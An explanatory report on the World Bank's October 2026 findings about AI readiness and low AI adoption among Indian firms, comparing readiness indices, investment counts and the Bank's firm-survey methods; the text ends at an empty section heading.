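# The World Bank's 2026 findings on AI readiness and AI use in India

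## What the World Bank published in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the World Bank published a new edition of the India Development Update, its twice-yearly report on the Indian economy, with a special focus on artificial intelligence (AI). The Bank placed India among the top ten emerging markets for AI readiness, meaning how well a country's infrastructure, skills, institutions and rules equip it to use AI. It also reported that about three quarters of the Indian firms it surveyed did not use AI, and that only 3.5% paid for AI software or subscriptions. Private investment in AI in India had more than tripled in a year.

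Indian news outlets led with different findings. The Press Trust of India, a news agency, led with the readiness ranking in a dispatch that Business Standard ran as *India among top 10 emerging markets in AI readiness* (2026). Business Today's *Around 75% of firms in India are still not using artificial intelligence* (2026) led with the share of firms that don't use AI. In the New Indian Express, Basu's *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (2026) covered both the jump in investment and the small share of firms that pay for AI. High readiness and low adoption are compatible, because readiness concerns what a country's firms could draw on and adoption concerns what they do. But the two findings rest on quite different kinds of evidence, and a reader who treats them as one will misread both.

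### The Bank and its reports

The World Bank is an international lender owned by its member governments. It finances public projects in developing countries, advises their governments and publishes economic research. Its *India* page lists 75 lending operations with $17.8 billion in commitments, mostly for water, farming, cities, schools, health and transport. The Bank's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation, had $10.3 billion at stake in India in June 2025, more than in any other country. So the Bank writes about India, and about AI there, as a creditor and investor as well as an analyst. Paul Procee, its acting country director, said at the October release that the World Bank Group was investing in "small AI", its name for cheap, targeted tools adapted to local needs. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but the advice to spread small AI comes from an institution that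 helps pay for it.

The India Development Update is the Bank's flagship report on the country. The World Bank's *India Development Update* (2024), a short guide to past editions, says the report covers recent economic developments and the policy questions that matter for long-run growth. Most of an edition covers standard topics. The World Bank's *April 2026 India Development Update* (2026) lists output and inflation, banking, foreign trade, the public finances and the outlook in its contents. Editions often add a special topic, such as exports in September 2024, a revision of India's GDP statistics in April 2026 and AI in October 2026. The Press Trust of India gave the October report's title as "India and Artificial Intelligence: Seizing the Development Opportunity".

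The India report is a companion to the World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026), subtitled "Adopting AI for Growth", which covers India, Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka. The update's second chapter is about AI and includes the same comparison of Indian and American firms. Because the comparison appears in both reports, press accounts differ on where the survey figures come from. Basu credited them to the India report, while Free Press Journal's *World Bank Raises India GDP Growth Forecast To 7.1% For FY27* credited them to the regional one. Both sets of figures come from an AI questionnaire that the Bank added to its Enterprise Surveys, for which it interviews registered private firms.

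The other is the World Bank's global *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which came out in August and supplies the framework for the rest. The Bank distinguishes three things a developing country can do with AI. It can adopt existing tools, adapt them to its own languages, data and institutions, or advance the technology by building frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) and the infrastructure to run them. Each step costs more and requires more skill than the one before. The Bank recommends starting with adoption and expects the largest benefits from adaptation. Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the Bank, applied this to India on the day of the October release, advising the country to spread existing applications first and invest only selectively in frontier work, according to webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026).

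The Bank's October reports on sub-Saharan Africa and on the Middle East and its neighbours also centred on AI. A week later, the Bank brought together the regional findings in a blog post, *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. Sub-Saharan Africa is an example of low readiness. It has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and about 900 million people there are offline.

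### The headline figures

The table lists the main numbers and the kind of evidence behind each. The Press Trust of India's dispatch is the source for the readiness rating and the figures for investment and global capability centres, which are offices in India where foreign companies do their own technology, finance or research work. The survey results come from Basu and the Bank's regional report, and the estimate for workers comes from Business Today.

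| Finding | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI readiness | Among the top 10 emerging markets | Index |
| Private AI investment in India | $1.2 billion in 2024, $4.1 billion in 2025 | Deal count |
| Professionals in global capability centres | 1.9 million in 2024, 2.36 million in 2025 | Headcount, not limited to AI jobs |
| Formal firms that use any AI | India 23.4%, United States 42.7% | Survey |
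| Firms that pay for AI | India 3.5%, United States 23.1% | Survey |
| The Bank's AI Adoption Index | India 0.27, United States 0.85 | Index built from survey answers |
| Workers in jobs that AI can complement | 14% | Model |
| GDP growth, April 2026 to March 2027 | 7.1%, up from 6.6% | Forecast |

The gap in AI use between Indian and American firms depends heavily on what counts as using AI. American firms are a little under twice as likely as Indian firms to use AI in some form, but more than six times as likely to pay for it. On the Adoption Index, which also covers advanced applications and use in a firm's core business, the American score is about three times the Indian score.

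The figures also cover different periods. The investment total is for calendar 2025, while the Bank dates the AI questionnaire behind its survey figures to 2025–26. Free Press Journal reported that AI use was close to zero in mid-2024 and had accelerated sharply since late that year, so the 23.4% figure is probably already out of date.

### What the terms mean

AI readiness refers to the preconditions for using AI. A year earlier, the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* assessed it on five dimensions: the government's own preparedness, digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and economic integration, and the legal framework. These do not include AI use, so a country can in principle score highly even if none of its firms use AI. South Asia scored below the average for developing economies on indices of all five, though the Bank added that the preconditions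 were missing particularly outside India.

The Bank pointed to three strengths for India: a large technical workforce, an information-technology industry with customers all over the world, and digital public infrastructure. This infrastructure consists of shared public systems on which companies and government agencies build their own services. It includes Aadhaar, the national identity system, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts by phone within seconds. A Bank economist had already singled out UPI in April as a reason India was well placed for AI, according to Rediff's *World Bank* (2026). A business that takes UPI payments has a bank account, a phone, a connection and a digital record of its sales. An AI tool could use all of these, but a business that takes UPI payments does not necessarily have such a tool.

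India is not strong on every precondition either, and a single readiness rank hides this unevenness. In the regional report, the Bank put South Asia's broadband speed below the average for other developing economies, although the region's electricity grid now does better than theirs. Both averages weight countries by population, and India has more than four fifths of the region's people, so the low broadband figure largely reflects India's speeds.

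"Emerging market" has no official definition. The term generally means a middle-income economy that is integrating into world markets, and institutions draw up different lists. The Bank's economists mostly use a broader category, "emerging market and developing economies", which they contrast with advanced economies. One inflation chart in the regional report covers 103 economies in the first group and 35 in the second. The headline's top-ten place among emerging markets leaves out the United States, Japan, Germany and other rich countries, so India could hold it while ranking well outside the global top ten.

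AI adoption means actual use of AI by firms, workers or the public. The rate depends on who is counted and what counts as use. For example, a firm whose staff draft letters with a free chatbot can be included in the 23.4% but not the 3.5%. The Bank's percentages also cover only formal firms, meaning those registered with the authorities, which leaves out most very small Indian businesses.

A country can score high on AI readiness even if few of its firms use AI. Suppose a country has 1,000 registered firms. Fifty are software companies, which together employ 100,000 engineers and sell most of their work abroad. The other 950 are shops, workshops and small factories. Everyone has a mobile connection and a payment app, and the country has a sensible data-protection law. It would score high on connectivity, skills, payments and law. But if all fifty software companies and one in ten of the other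 firms use AI, that is only 145 firms, or 14.5%. Tripling investment in the software companies would not change that share. A neighbouring country with hardly any engineers would have a higher share if a fifth of its shopkeepers used a chatbot for their orders.

In an economy like India's, engineers, investment and foreign customers can be concentrated in a small part, while a survey of firms also covers the rest. In its October blog post, the Bank argued that many firms and governments lack the organised data, digital skills and capable management to use AI tools. It no longer saw the technology itself as the main bottleneck, because cloud services had made powerful tools cheap and easy to access.

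### The growth forecast and the Bank's caveat

Alongside the AI findings, the Bank raised its forecast for India's growth in FY27 (April 2026 to March 2027) from 6.6% to 7.1%. It had made the lower forecast in April, after the conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the World Bank's *April 2026 India Development Update Executive Summary* (2026). The economy then held up better than the Bank had expected. It grew 7.8% in the first quarter of FY27, and stronger exports and industry made up for a poor monsoon, according to The Pioneer's *World Bank raises India’s FY27 GDP growth forecast to 7.1%* (2026). The Bank forecast growth of 7.2% for the following year and 7% for the year after that, assuming energy supplies return to normal in early 2027. The OECD also forecast 7.1% for FY27, and the Asian Development Bank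 forecast 7%.

The Pioneer does not mention AI among the reasons it gives for the upgrade. Some headlines linked the two stories, but the Bank treated AI as a possible source of productivity growth later on. Its regional report presents AI mainly as a risk in the near term, because a slump in global AI investment would hurt South Asia, though less than other developing regions.

The Bank's India report said that the long-term effects of AI on the economy and the labour market remain uncertain. The Press Trust of India reported this caveat, as did Sangeetha G (2026) in *India To Grow by 7.1% in FY27*, written for the Deccan Chronicle. The Bank's own evidence is mixed. In its summary of the World Development Report, the Indian news agency IANS (2026) described small farmers in the state of Telangana who saved up to $560 each with the help of AI weather forecasts, but it also reported a warning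 about call-centre and entry-level technology jobs. Nearly three quarters of Indian firms told the Bank that they expected little or no productivity gain from faster AI development over the next three years, while about 8% expected a gain of 20% or more.

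## The readiness ranking

Paul Procee, the World Bank's acting country director, said "India is one of the top 10 leading emerging-market performers on AI readiness," according to a Press Trust of India dispatch that Business Standard published. The dispatch does not include India's position within the ten, its score or the name of the index.

Other coverage from the same week doesn't supply the missing details. Basu wrote that the Bank's report had India among the leading emerging-market economies, but didn't mention the number ten. Sangeetha G reported only that India was well positioned to harness AI, and Free Press Journal didn't mention readiness. The World Bank's web page for its companion report on South Asia has no readiness ranking either. The India report may well name the index, but readers who relied on the coverage couldn't learn which index it was, which year it described, how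 many countries it compared or where in the ten India ranked.

Some headlines also extended the claim to the whole world. Amar Ujala (2026), a Hindi newspaper, placed India among the world's top ten countries in its headline, although the summary beneath it limited the comparison to emerging markets. The Malayalam newspaper Siraj Daily also placed India among the top ten countries advancing in AI. India ranked 72nd of 174 economies on the International Monetary Fund's index.

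### How a composite index works

Readiness rankings come from composite indices, and the people who compile them make choices at every step. They begin by picking indicators that they think matter for using AI, such as broadband speed, the number of science graduates or the existence of a data-protection law. These come in different units, so nobody can simply add them up. The compilers therefore rescale each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

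rescaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

They then multiply each rescaled value by a weight, which sets how much that indicator counts, and add up the results. The weights sum to 1, so the final score also lies between 0 and 1. They rank the countries by this score.

The weights alone can determine how countries rank. For example, a ranking of three invented countries might use two indicators, the number of software engineers and the share of people online.

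| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 1,050,000 | 550,000 | 50,000 |
| Engineers, rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| People online | 50% | 74% | 90% |
| People online, rescaled | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Score if engineers count for 70% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Score if engineers count for 30% | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

When engineers count for 70% of the score, A comes first and C last. When they count for 30%, the order reverses. With equal weights, B comes first with 0.55, and A and C each score 0.50. The countries' data are the same in all three rankings. The weights reflect a judgment about whether engineers or connections matter more for AI, and an index can't show whether that judgment is right.

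Compilers of an index can use a statistical procedure to set the weights, as the World Bank did for an index of power cuts in its regional report. It used five variables: how often outages happen, how long they last, how many firms suffer them, how much revenue firms lose, and how many firms call electricity a severe constraint. It standardised these, which usually means measuring how far each country is from the average, and took the weights from a principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between countries as possible, which gives large weights to variables that rise and fall together.

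That means the compilers don't choose the weights, but a large weight shows only that a variable is correlated with the others. If local-language data mattered a great deal for AI but had little to do with a country's broadband or schooling, the procedure would give it a small weight. The compilers still choose which variables to include and which years they cover. The Bank averaged its outage data over 2009–25, so earlier outages still affect the score of a country that has recently repaired its grid.

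### India's place in the published indices

India's rank ranges from third to 72nd in the world, depending on the index. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, reports the IMF's result in *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. IndBiz, another government site, reports the result from UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) in *India climbs to 36th in global frontier tech readiness*. Governance Now's *AI@Work* (2026) gives the ranking from Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool.

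The Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a think tank in Delhi, produces the fourth index with Prosus, a Dutch technology investor with large holdings in Indian internet companies. The Pioneer's *India ranks 4th globally on AI performance; 5th in digital economy rankings* reported the 2026 result.

The last column of the table shows what each result implies for India's place among emerging markets, defined here as all economies that are not advanced.

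| Index | Edition | India's place | Place among emerging markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | 2024 | 72nd of 174 | 34th at best |
| UNCTAD Readiness for Frontier Technologies | 2025 | 36th of 170 | Possibly in the top 10 |
| ICRIER-Prosus CHIPS-AI index | 2026 | 4th | 2nd |
| Stanford Global AI Vibrancy ranking | 2025 | 3rd | 3rd at worst |

The IMF's index has four parts: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. India scored 0.49, according to IndiaAI. Singapore (0.80), Denmark (0.78) and the United States (0.77) were among the highest. China came 31st with 0.63, and Sri Lanka came 92nd with 0.43. Those two countries are 61 places apart but differ by only 0.20, so a hundredth of a point in the middle of the ranking corresponds to about three places. A small revision to one indicator could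 therefore move India several places even if nothing in the country had changed.

UNCTAD's index covers advanced technologies in general, including AI. It measures the deployment of information technology, skills, research, industrial capacity and access to finance. India rose from 48th in 2022 to 36th. IndBiz reported that India ranked third for research and tenth for industrial capacity. It must have ranked much lower on at least some of the other three measures to finish 36th overall.

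Stanford's tool measures how active a country's AI sector is, using indicators such as research, investment and talent. ICRIER's ranking is part of its *State of India's Digital Economy* report, which also placed India fifth among the world's digital economies, up from eighth in 2025.

### Which index could be behind the claim

In October 2025 the World Bank compared South Asia's AI readiness with that of other regions, using two existing indices. Four of the comparison's five dimensions came from the IMF's index. The fifth, government readiness, came from the Government AI Readiness Index, which the consultancy Oxford Insights compiles from 40 indicators covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Both indices are obvious candidates for the source of the 2026 claim.

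The 2024 edition of the IMF's index almost certainly isn't the source, at least as a plain ranking, because 71 economies ranked ahead of India. No chart in the Bank's regional report includes more than 38 advanced economies. Even if all 38 outranked India, so did 33 emerging or developing economies. India could be in the top ten only if the Bank used a newer edition in which India ranked much higher, or a much shorter list of emerging markets.

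The Stanford and ICRIER rankings, by contrast, place India too high. ICRIER put only the United States, China and Singapore ahead of India, so India would be second among emerging markets, behind China. An official praising India would be unlikely to describe second place as "top 10". UNCTAD's result fits better, because India would be in the top ten among emerging markets if at least 26 of the 35 countries ahead of it were advanced economies, which is plausible. But UNCTAD's index covers frontier technologies, which would make it an odd basis for a statement about AI.

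The remaining possible sources for the ranking are the Oxford index and the Bank's own work. The Bank's 2025 post doesn't give India's position in the Oxford index. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) sets out a framework for AI readiness called the 4Cs: connectivity, compute (the chips and data centres that run AI), context (training data, models and applications) and competency (digital skills). The Bank compared countries on all four, so it could have produced its own ranking.

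Another possibility is that by "performers" Procee meant countries that do well for their income. A World Bank blog post used the IMF's 2023 scores to identify "overperformers" within separate income groups, and such a country may still rank low overall. If the top ten is a list of that kind, India could be on it despite ranking 72nd. But the claim would then mean that India is readier than expected for a country as poor as it is, not that it is among the readiest.

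### Why India's place moves so much

The largest source of disagreement between indexes is probably whether they count national totals or divide by population. If the invented country A has 1.05 billion people, B has 100 million and C has 5 million, then A has one engineer per thousand people, B has 5.5 and C has ten. A's rescaled score for engineers drops from 1 to 0, and C's rises from 0 to 1. A already had the smallest share of people online, so it now ranks last whatever the weights.

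India is in much the same position as A. According to ICRIER's report, it has $328 billion in digitally delivered trade and the world's second-largest pool of AI talent. These are totals, and India has more people than any other country. The trade figure comes to about $225 per person. Metro Vaartha's *India ranks 4th globally on AI performance* quoted another finding from the report, that India and China together account for nearly two-fifths of AI adoption worldwide. But the two countries have more than a third of the world's people, so by that measure their people use AI only slightly more than the world average.

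Totals can't be the whole of ICRIER's index, though, because Singapore came third with about six million people.

Governance Now reported, from Stanford's data, that AI skills are 2.5 times as common in India as the global average "across the same set of occupations". The figure compares Indians with foreigners who do the same jobs, not whole populations. It means that an Indian software engineer is more likely to have AI skills than one elsewhere, but it doesn't measure what share of Indians are software engineers. A country where hardly anyone had such a job could still get a high figure.

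India's place also depends on whether an index measures the ability to build AI, the conditions for using it, or actual use. In the World Bank's 2025 report on digital trends, India accounts for 0.2% of the world's notable AI models, against 62% for the United States and 13% for China. The same report lists India among the countries that sent the most traffic to ChatGPT in April 2025. So an index of model-building would put India far behind the leaders, and an index of total chatbot use would put it near the top. Neither would be a good guide to the typical Indian firm. The Bank's AI Adoption Index is based on firms' own answers and is not a readiness index.

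The choice of comparison group can make a weak result look strong. Only three middle-income countries have produced any notable AI models: China, India and Argentina. India ranks second among them, but its share is about one sixty-fifth of China's.

Changing the group can even reorder the countries that stay in it. Suppose the compilers add a fourth country, D, with 4,050,000 engineers and 60% of its people online. D now has the most engineers, so A's rescaled value for engineers falls from 1 to 0.25 and B's from 0.5 to 0.125. With engineers at 70% of the weight, A's score drops to about 0.18 and B's to 0.27, while C's stays at 0.30. The order of the original three has reversed, although their data and the weights haven't changed. Some compilers avoid this by rescaling against fixed limits. Where they don't, a country's place in an emerging-market ranking can depend on whether the compilers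 removed the advanced economies before or after calculating the scores.

### Size, official plans and what an index is for

Size probably helps to explain why India came third or fourth on some lists, since indices with many national totals in them favour large countries. But it can't explain a high place on every index. Denmark and Singapore, with about six million people each, are near the top of the IMF's index, well above both China and India. Countries may also rise in these rankings by publishing plans, though neither size nor a plan gives people access to AI.

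The complaint about plans is stronger for indexes that score government policy. A government can publish an AI strategy or pass a law within a year or two, while better broadband and schooling take much longer. If an index gives credit for having a strategy, publishing one raises the score whether or not any ministry carries it out. The Oxford index and the regulatory part of the IMF's index are the most vulnerable to this. None of the five parts of UNCTAD's index covers government policy, and India still rose 12 places in the latest edition, so official plans are not the only reason India has moved up.

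Defenders of the indices can reply that the indices are meant to find gaps, not to forecast use. The Bank has used them this way. Its 2025 comparison examined South Asia's weaknesses one dimension at a time and recommended investment in the technology and institutions that support a digital economy. Its post on overperformers separated the IMF's scores into their parts to see what explained the high scores in each income group. Public First, a consultancy, assessed India in a similar way using the Global AI Index, which the British news company Tortoise compiles. It found that India was strong in talent and in its operating environment, but behind other second-tier AI powers in infrastructure and development.

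This is a good defence of the component scores but a much weaker one of a headline rank, because combining the components hides the gaps a government would want to find. A rank of 36th shows neither India's third place for research nor its weaker results elsewhere. "Top 10" is even less precise, since it covers every place from first to tenth.

The recent rise in AI use among Indian firms also suggests that readiness is a poor guide to when firms will start using AI. Broadband, schooling and the law can't have changed nearly as much since mid-2024 as AI use has. Something else must have driven most of the increase, most likely the spread of cheap, general-purpose chatbots.

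Readiness matters more for countries at the bottom of the ranking. According to the World Bank, low-income countries generated less than 1% of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, while middle-income countries generated more than 40%. People without an internet connection cannot use a chatbot. Most of India's formal firms already have one, so moving a few places up or down a readiness ranking probably makes little difference to how many of them use AI.

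## Counts of investment and technology jobs

Private investment in Indian AI companies rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $4.1 billion in 2025. Totals for 2025 range from about $0.5 billion to $4.1 billion, depending on which companies are classed as AI companies and which deals are counted. Investment totals therefore depend on judgment, although they don't require choosing weights as a readiness score does.

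The Bank's figure almost certainly comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that puts India at $4.09 billion. The 2024 figure also fits. In June, Business Today's *Can India's AI dream survive a 90x funding cap with the US?* (2026) compared India's $1.2 billion with $109.1 billion for the United States, and the growth rate Stanford gives for American investment implies almost the same US total.

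### What the $4.1 billion includes

Quid, a data company, compiles the investment figures for Stanford from company profiles and deals in two commercial databases, Capital IQ and Crunchbase. According to Stanford HAI, Quid searches companies' descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", then adds up the private placements of the companies it finds. A private placement is a sale of new shares or debt to chosen investors, so the total can include borrowing as well as venture capital.

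The search is broad and can match both a start-up that trains language models and a delivery company that advertises its use of machine learning. The investment total includes all the money each matching company raised, whether or not that money pays for AI.

Quid leaves out the smallest companies. Stanford describes the cut-off as $1.5 million in total funding since 2013, while Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026), which republishes the data, describes it as an investment of more than $1.5 million. The difference hardly matters here, because a hundred missing rounds of $1 million would add only $0.1 billion.

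Stanford counts mergers, stock-market flotations and purchases of minority stakes separately. According to Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), the data also exclude public funding, companies' own research and capital spending, and all listed companies. Microsoft's spending of its own cash on a data centre in India is therefore not part of the $4.1 billion. Money that a private Indian cloud company raises to build one could count, because Quid records what companies raise, not what they buy.

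The country totals appear to be based on where companies have their headquarters. If so, a start-up with a head office in California counts as American even if most of its engineers work in Bengaluru. The investors' nationality makes no difference, so the Business Today headline *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) is slightly misleading. The $15 billion is what Indian AI companies received between 2013 and 2025 from investors in any country.

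### Whether a few large deals explain the jump

Stanford counts 108 newly funded companies in India in 2025, up from 74 in 2024 according to the previous year's index, as reproduced in the Japanese bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). That is a rise of 46%, against 71% worldwide. The money going to Indian companies rose by about 240%, against 128% worldwide. Stanford doesn't give the number of Indian deals, but since the number of newly funded companies grew more slowly than it did worldwide and the money grew faster, deals in India must have become much larger, or companies that had raised money before must have raised much more.

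CB Insights, another company that tracks start-up funding, found only $1.34 billion of AI funding in India in 2025, according to *India’s Share of Global AI Funding Stands at 0.6% in 2025* (2026), a post by the Indian stockbroker Angel One. Funding rose by about a third, from $1 billion, while the number of deals fell from 228 to 198, which also suggests a few large transactions.

The two counts nearly agreed for 2024 but differed by $2.75 billion for 2025. Quid's total is usually larger. Its 2025 figures for the world and for the United States are each about 1.5 times those of CB Insights, but its figure for India is three times as large. At a ratio of 1.5, Quid would have found about $2 billion in India. The other $2 billion probably comes from a few large transactions that met Quid's rules but not those of CB Insights, such as debt sales or fundraising by companies that use AI without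 specialising in it.

Two Indian counts are also well below Quid's. Nasscom, the technology industry's trade body, and the consultancy Zinnov found that AI made up 91% of the $2.3 billion that "deeptech" start-ups raised, as reported in People Matters' *Indian startups raise $9.1 billion as AI drives 91% of deeptech investments*. In Inc42's *Annual Indian Startup Trends Report, 2025* (2025), AI accounts for 4.5% of $11 billion in start-up funding.

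| Who counted | What they counted | AI funding in India, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quid, for Stanford HAI | Private placements by companies that match AI keywords | $4.09 billion |
| Nasscom and Zinnov | The AI share of deeptech funding | About $2.1 billion |
| CB Insights | Venture capital and private equity for AI companies | $1.34 billion |
| Inc42 | The AI share of all start-up funding | About $0.5 billion |

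Quid's total is also large compared with the whole Indian market. Indian technology start-ups raised $10.5 billion in 2025, according to figures from the data company Tracxn reported in The Week's *India tech startups raise USD 10.5 bn in 2025* (2025). If both figures were right and covered the same kinds of deal, AI companies would have received 39% of the money. Yet the year's largest rounds included $300 million for Zepto, a grocery-delivery company, and $275 million for GreenLine, a trucking company. Bain & Company's *India Venture Capital Report 2026* (2026) gives a higher total of about $16 billion, which would lower the AI share to 26%. Bain also found that deals of $250 million or more had doubled.

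The low starting point also makes the increase look bigger. UN Trade and Development put private AI investment in India at $1.4 billion in 2023, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks 10th with $1.4 Billion Private Investment in AI*, so 2024 was a slightly weak year. Even so, 27% of the investment Stanford records for Indian AI companies since 2013 came in 2025. Our World in Data warns that single large deals can cause spikes, and a few such deals could easily have caused one in 2025.

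All four counts are defensible, but they measure different things. Quid's is a reasonable measure of investment in Indian companies with some connection to AI. It probably overstates investment in companies whose main business is AI by a factor of two or three.

### India beside other countries

Quid at least uses the same definitions for every country. By its figures, India ranked sixth for investment in 2025, just behind Canada and ahead of Germany. Only two other emerging markets, China and Saudi Arabia, were among the 15 countries that Stanford lists. Other emerging markets, including Brazil, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, must each have received less than Sweden, which came last on the list with $0.97 billion.

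The table also shows these totals per person and as a share of annual GDP, using rounded figures for India (1.46 billion people and a GDP of $4 trillion), China (1.41 billion and $19.5 trillion), the United States (345 million and $31 trillion) and Saudi Arabia (35 million and $1.3 trillion). India's $4.09 billion comes to $2.80 per person ($4.09 billion ÷ 1.46 billion) and 0.10% of GDP ($4.09 billion ÷ $4 trillion).

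| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 | Per person | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.88 billion | $830 | 0.9% |
| China | $12.41 billion | $8.80 | 0.06% |
| India | $4.09 billion | $2.80 | 0.10% |
| Saudi Arabia | $2.03 billion | $58 | 0.16% |

India's statisticians revised nominal GDP down in February 2026, as the World Bank noted in April, but the change is too small to affect the rounded share.

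India received a third as much private AI investment per person as China, but more as a share of its economy. This comparison makes India look stronger relative to China than it is, because Quid's private totals leave out China's state-run investment funds, known as government guidance funds. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $132 billion of private investment that Stanford records for China since 2013.

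American companies received 91 times as much investment as Indian companies in 2024, 70 times as much in 2025, and 49 times as much from 2013 to 2025. Investment in India tripled in 2025, which narrowed the ratio, but the difference in dollars grew from $108 billion to $282 billion. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in March 2025, nearly ten times India's total for the year.

### Data centres and the IndiaAI Mission

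News about AI in India includes much larger sums than the $4.1 billion private investment total, mostly for data centres. In December 2025 Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure, and Amazon pledged more than $35 billion by 2030. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* added the two pledges to get $52.5 billion, nearly 13 times the private investment total.

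The $4.1 billion is money that companies raised in one year, while the pledges are plans for several years that the two companies could still change. Amazon's $35 billion would average about $7 billion a year over five years, and it covers logistics as well as AI. Companies anywhere can rent computing from a data centre in India, so building one doesn't mean that Indian firms will use it.

The government has also budgeted ₹10,371 crore (103.7 billion rupees) of public money for the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme. According to Business Today, the mission pays for computing capacity, access to datasets, public infrastructure and "sovereign" AI models (models under Indian control). KPMG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Bharat* (2026) puts public money for national AI development at $1.1 billion, which matches the mission's budget at recent exchange rates. The cabinet approved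 the mission in March 2024 for five years, so its budget averages a little over $0.2 billion a year, about a twentieth of Quid's total for private investment in 2025.

The mission's budget is small, but it may help ordinary users more than its size suggests, because a government can pay for datasets in minor Indian languages. Private investors have little reason to fund a dataset that every competitor could then use.

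### Jobs in global capability centres

The Bank paired the investment figure with employment in foreign companies' global capability centres, which rose about 24%, from 1.9 million professionals in 2024 to 2.36 million in 2025. Basu warned that the employment figure covers all professional staff at the centres, not just those in AI jobs.

The headcount can't show whether AI jobs grew. Suppose 5% of the staff, or 95,000 people, worked on AI in 2024. With a total staff of 2.36 million in 2025, the centres would have added 23,000 AI jobs if the share stayed at 5%, 141,000 if it doubled to 10%, and none if it fell to 4%.

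Some of the 460,000 may not be new jobs for India either. When an American bank moves work from an Indian outsourcing company to its own capability centre in Hyderabad, employment rises at the centre and falls at the outsourcer. Capability centres employ only about 0.4% of India's roughly 600 million workers.

The growth of these centres is still relevant to AI readiness because it shows that foreign companies can find large numbers of skilled technical staff in India, which is one of the strengths the Bank credits the country with. It is much weaker evidence of AI use by Indian firms. A centre may use AI heavily under licences its parent company bought abroad, and a survey of firms would count a centre with 10,000 staff as one firm.

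### Why funding can surge while few firms use AI

AI investment goes mostly to companies that sell AI or build it into their products, and these are too few to change the national share of firms that use AI by much. Stanford counts only 542 Indian AI companies that received funding between 2013 and 2025.

The sellers and users of AI can be in different countries. An Indian start-up could sell all its software to American hospitals, which would raise investment in India without putting AI into any Indian firm. A shopkeeper in Pune who writes advertisements with ChatGPT is using AI, but any money this attracts goes to OpenAI in California.

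International figures suggest that the link between AI funding and AI use is weak. The United States received 83% of the world's private AI investment in 2025 but ranked 24th in Stanford HAI's comparison of generative AI use, with 28.3% of people using it. The United Arab Emirates reached 54%, although its AI companies received less than $1 billion. The usage figures cover people, not firms, but they show that a country can widely use AI that other countries paid to develop.

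Another explanation is delay, because investors pay for products that don't exist yet and customers then need time to reorganise their work around them. CB Insights found that 82% of India's AI funding went to early-stage start-ups, many of which will have little to sell for a year or more. In its 2025 report on digital trends, the World Bank put deliberate AI adoption by firms at only 8% even in advanced economies, and argued that the long-term gains depend on skills, new ways of working and further inventions. It also cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades for this reason.

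AI use has risen quickly among Indian firms since mid-2024, which is hard to reconcile with a delay of decades. A delay that long is more plausible for software that a firm has to buy, connect to its own records and train its staff to use than for a ready-made chatbot, which a firm can start using in an afternoon. If the start-ups funded in 2025 reach Indian customers, the effect is more likely to appear in the share of firms that pay for AI, and not before 2027.

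## The World Bank's survey of Indian firms

NielsenIQ, a market-research company, surveyed 1,355 Indian businesses by telephone for the World Bank in March and April 2026. The survey found that 23.4% of firms use AI in any form and 3.5% pay for it. India's score on the Bank's AI Adoption Index also comes from this survey. These are the Bank's only headline figures that are direct evidence of what ordinary firms do with AI.

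### How the Bank chose the firms

The Bank started from its Enterprise Survey, a general survey of the private sector. NielsenIQ completed 10,479 interviews for the survey across India between April 2025 and April 2026, on topics including electricity, finance, bribery and management. The World Bank (2026) sorted eligible businesses by industry, size and region, then drew a random sample from each group. It reports a response rate of 96.2%, which is unusually high for a survey of managers.

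NielsenIQ then called some of these firms back about AI. The World Bank (2026) lists questions on the use of technology and AI, jobs, constraints, expectations and policy. Researchers can download the questionnaire and the Bank's data file, which has 132 variables for each firm, and match each firm's answers to those it gave in the earlier interview. They could use the data to check the Bank's percentages or calculate AI use by industry.

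The Bank offered the first interviews in ten languages and the AI interviews in seven: English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam and Assamese. It dropped Bengali, Gujarati and Marathi, the main languages of three large commercial states, West Bengal, Gujarat and Maharashtra. Owners who speak neither Hindi nor English are probably less likely than others to use a chatbot, so losing them would raise the measured share of users. The effect is probably small, because most of the first interviews took place in Hindi or English.

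Only 13% of the firms in the Enterprise Survey ended up in the follow-up, so the Bank had to reweight their answers. Each firm in the original survey has a weight, which is the number of businesses it stands for. The Bank multiplied this by an adjustment for the firms that didn't take part in the second round:

final weight = original weight × follow-up adjustment

Suppose each textile workshop in the original survey represents 50 workshops, and one in eight of the workshops interviewed took part again. The adjustment factor is then 8, so each workshop that took part again represents 400.

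Reweighting can correct for differences the Bank already knew about, such as too many large firms among those that answered the second call, but not for differences in managers' interest in AI. Managers who have never used a chatbot may well decline a call about AI, and if many did, the true share of users is below 23.4%.

### The businesses outside the survey

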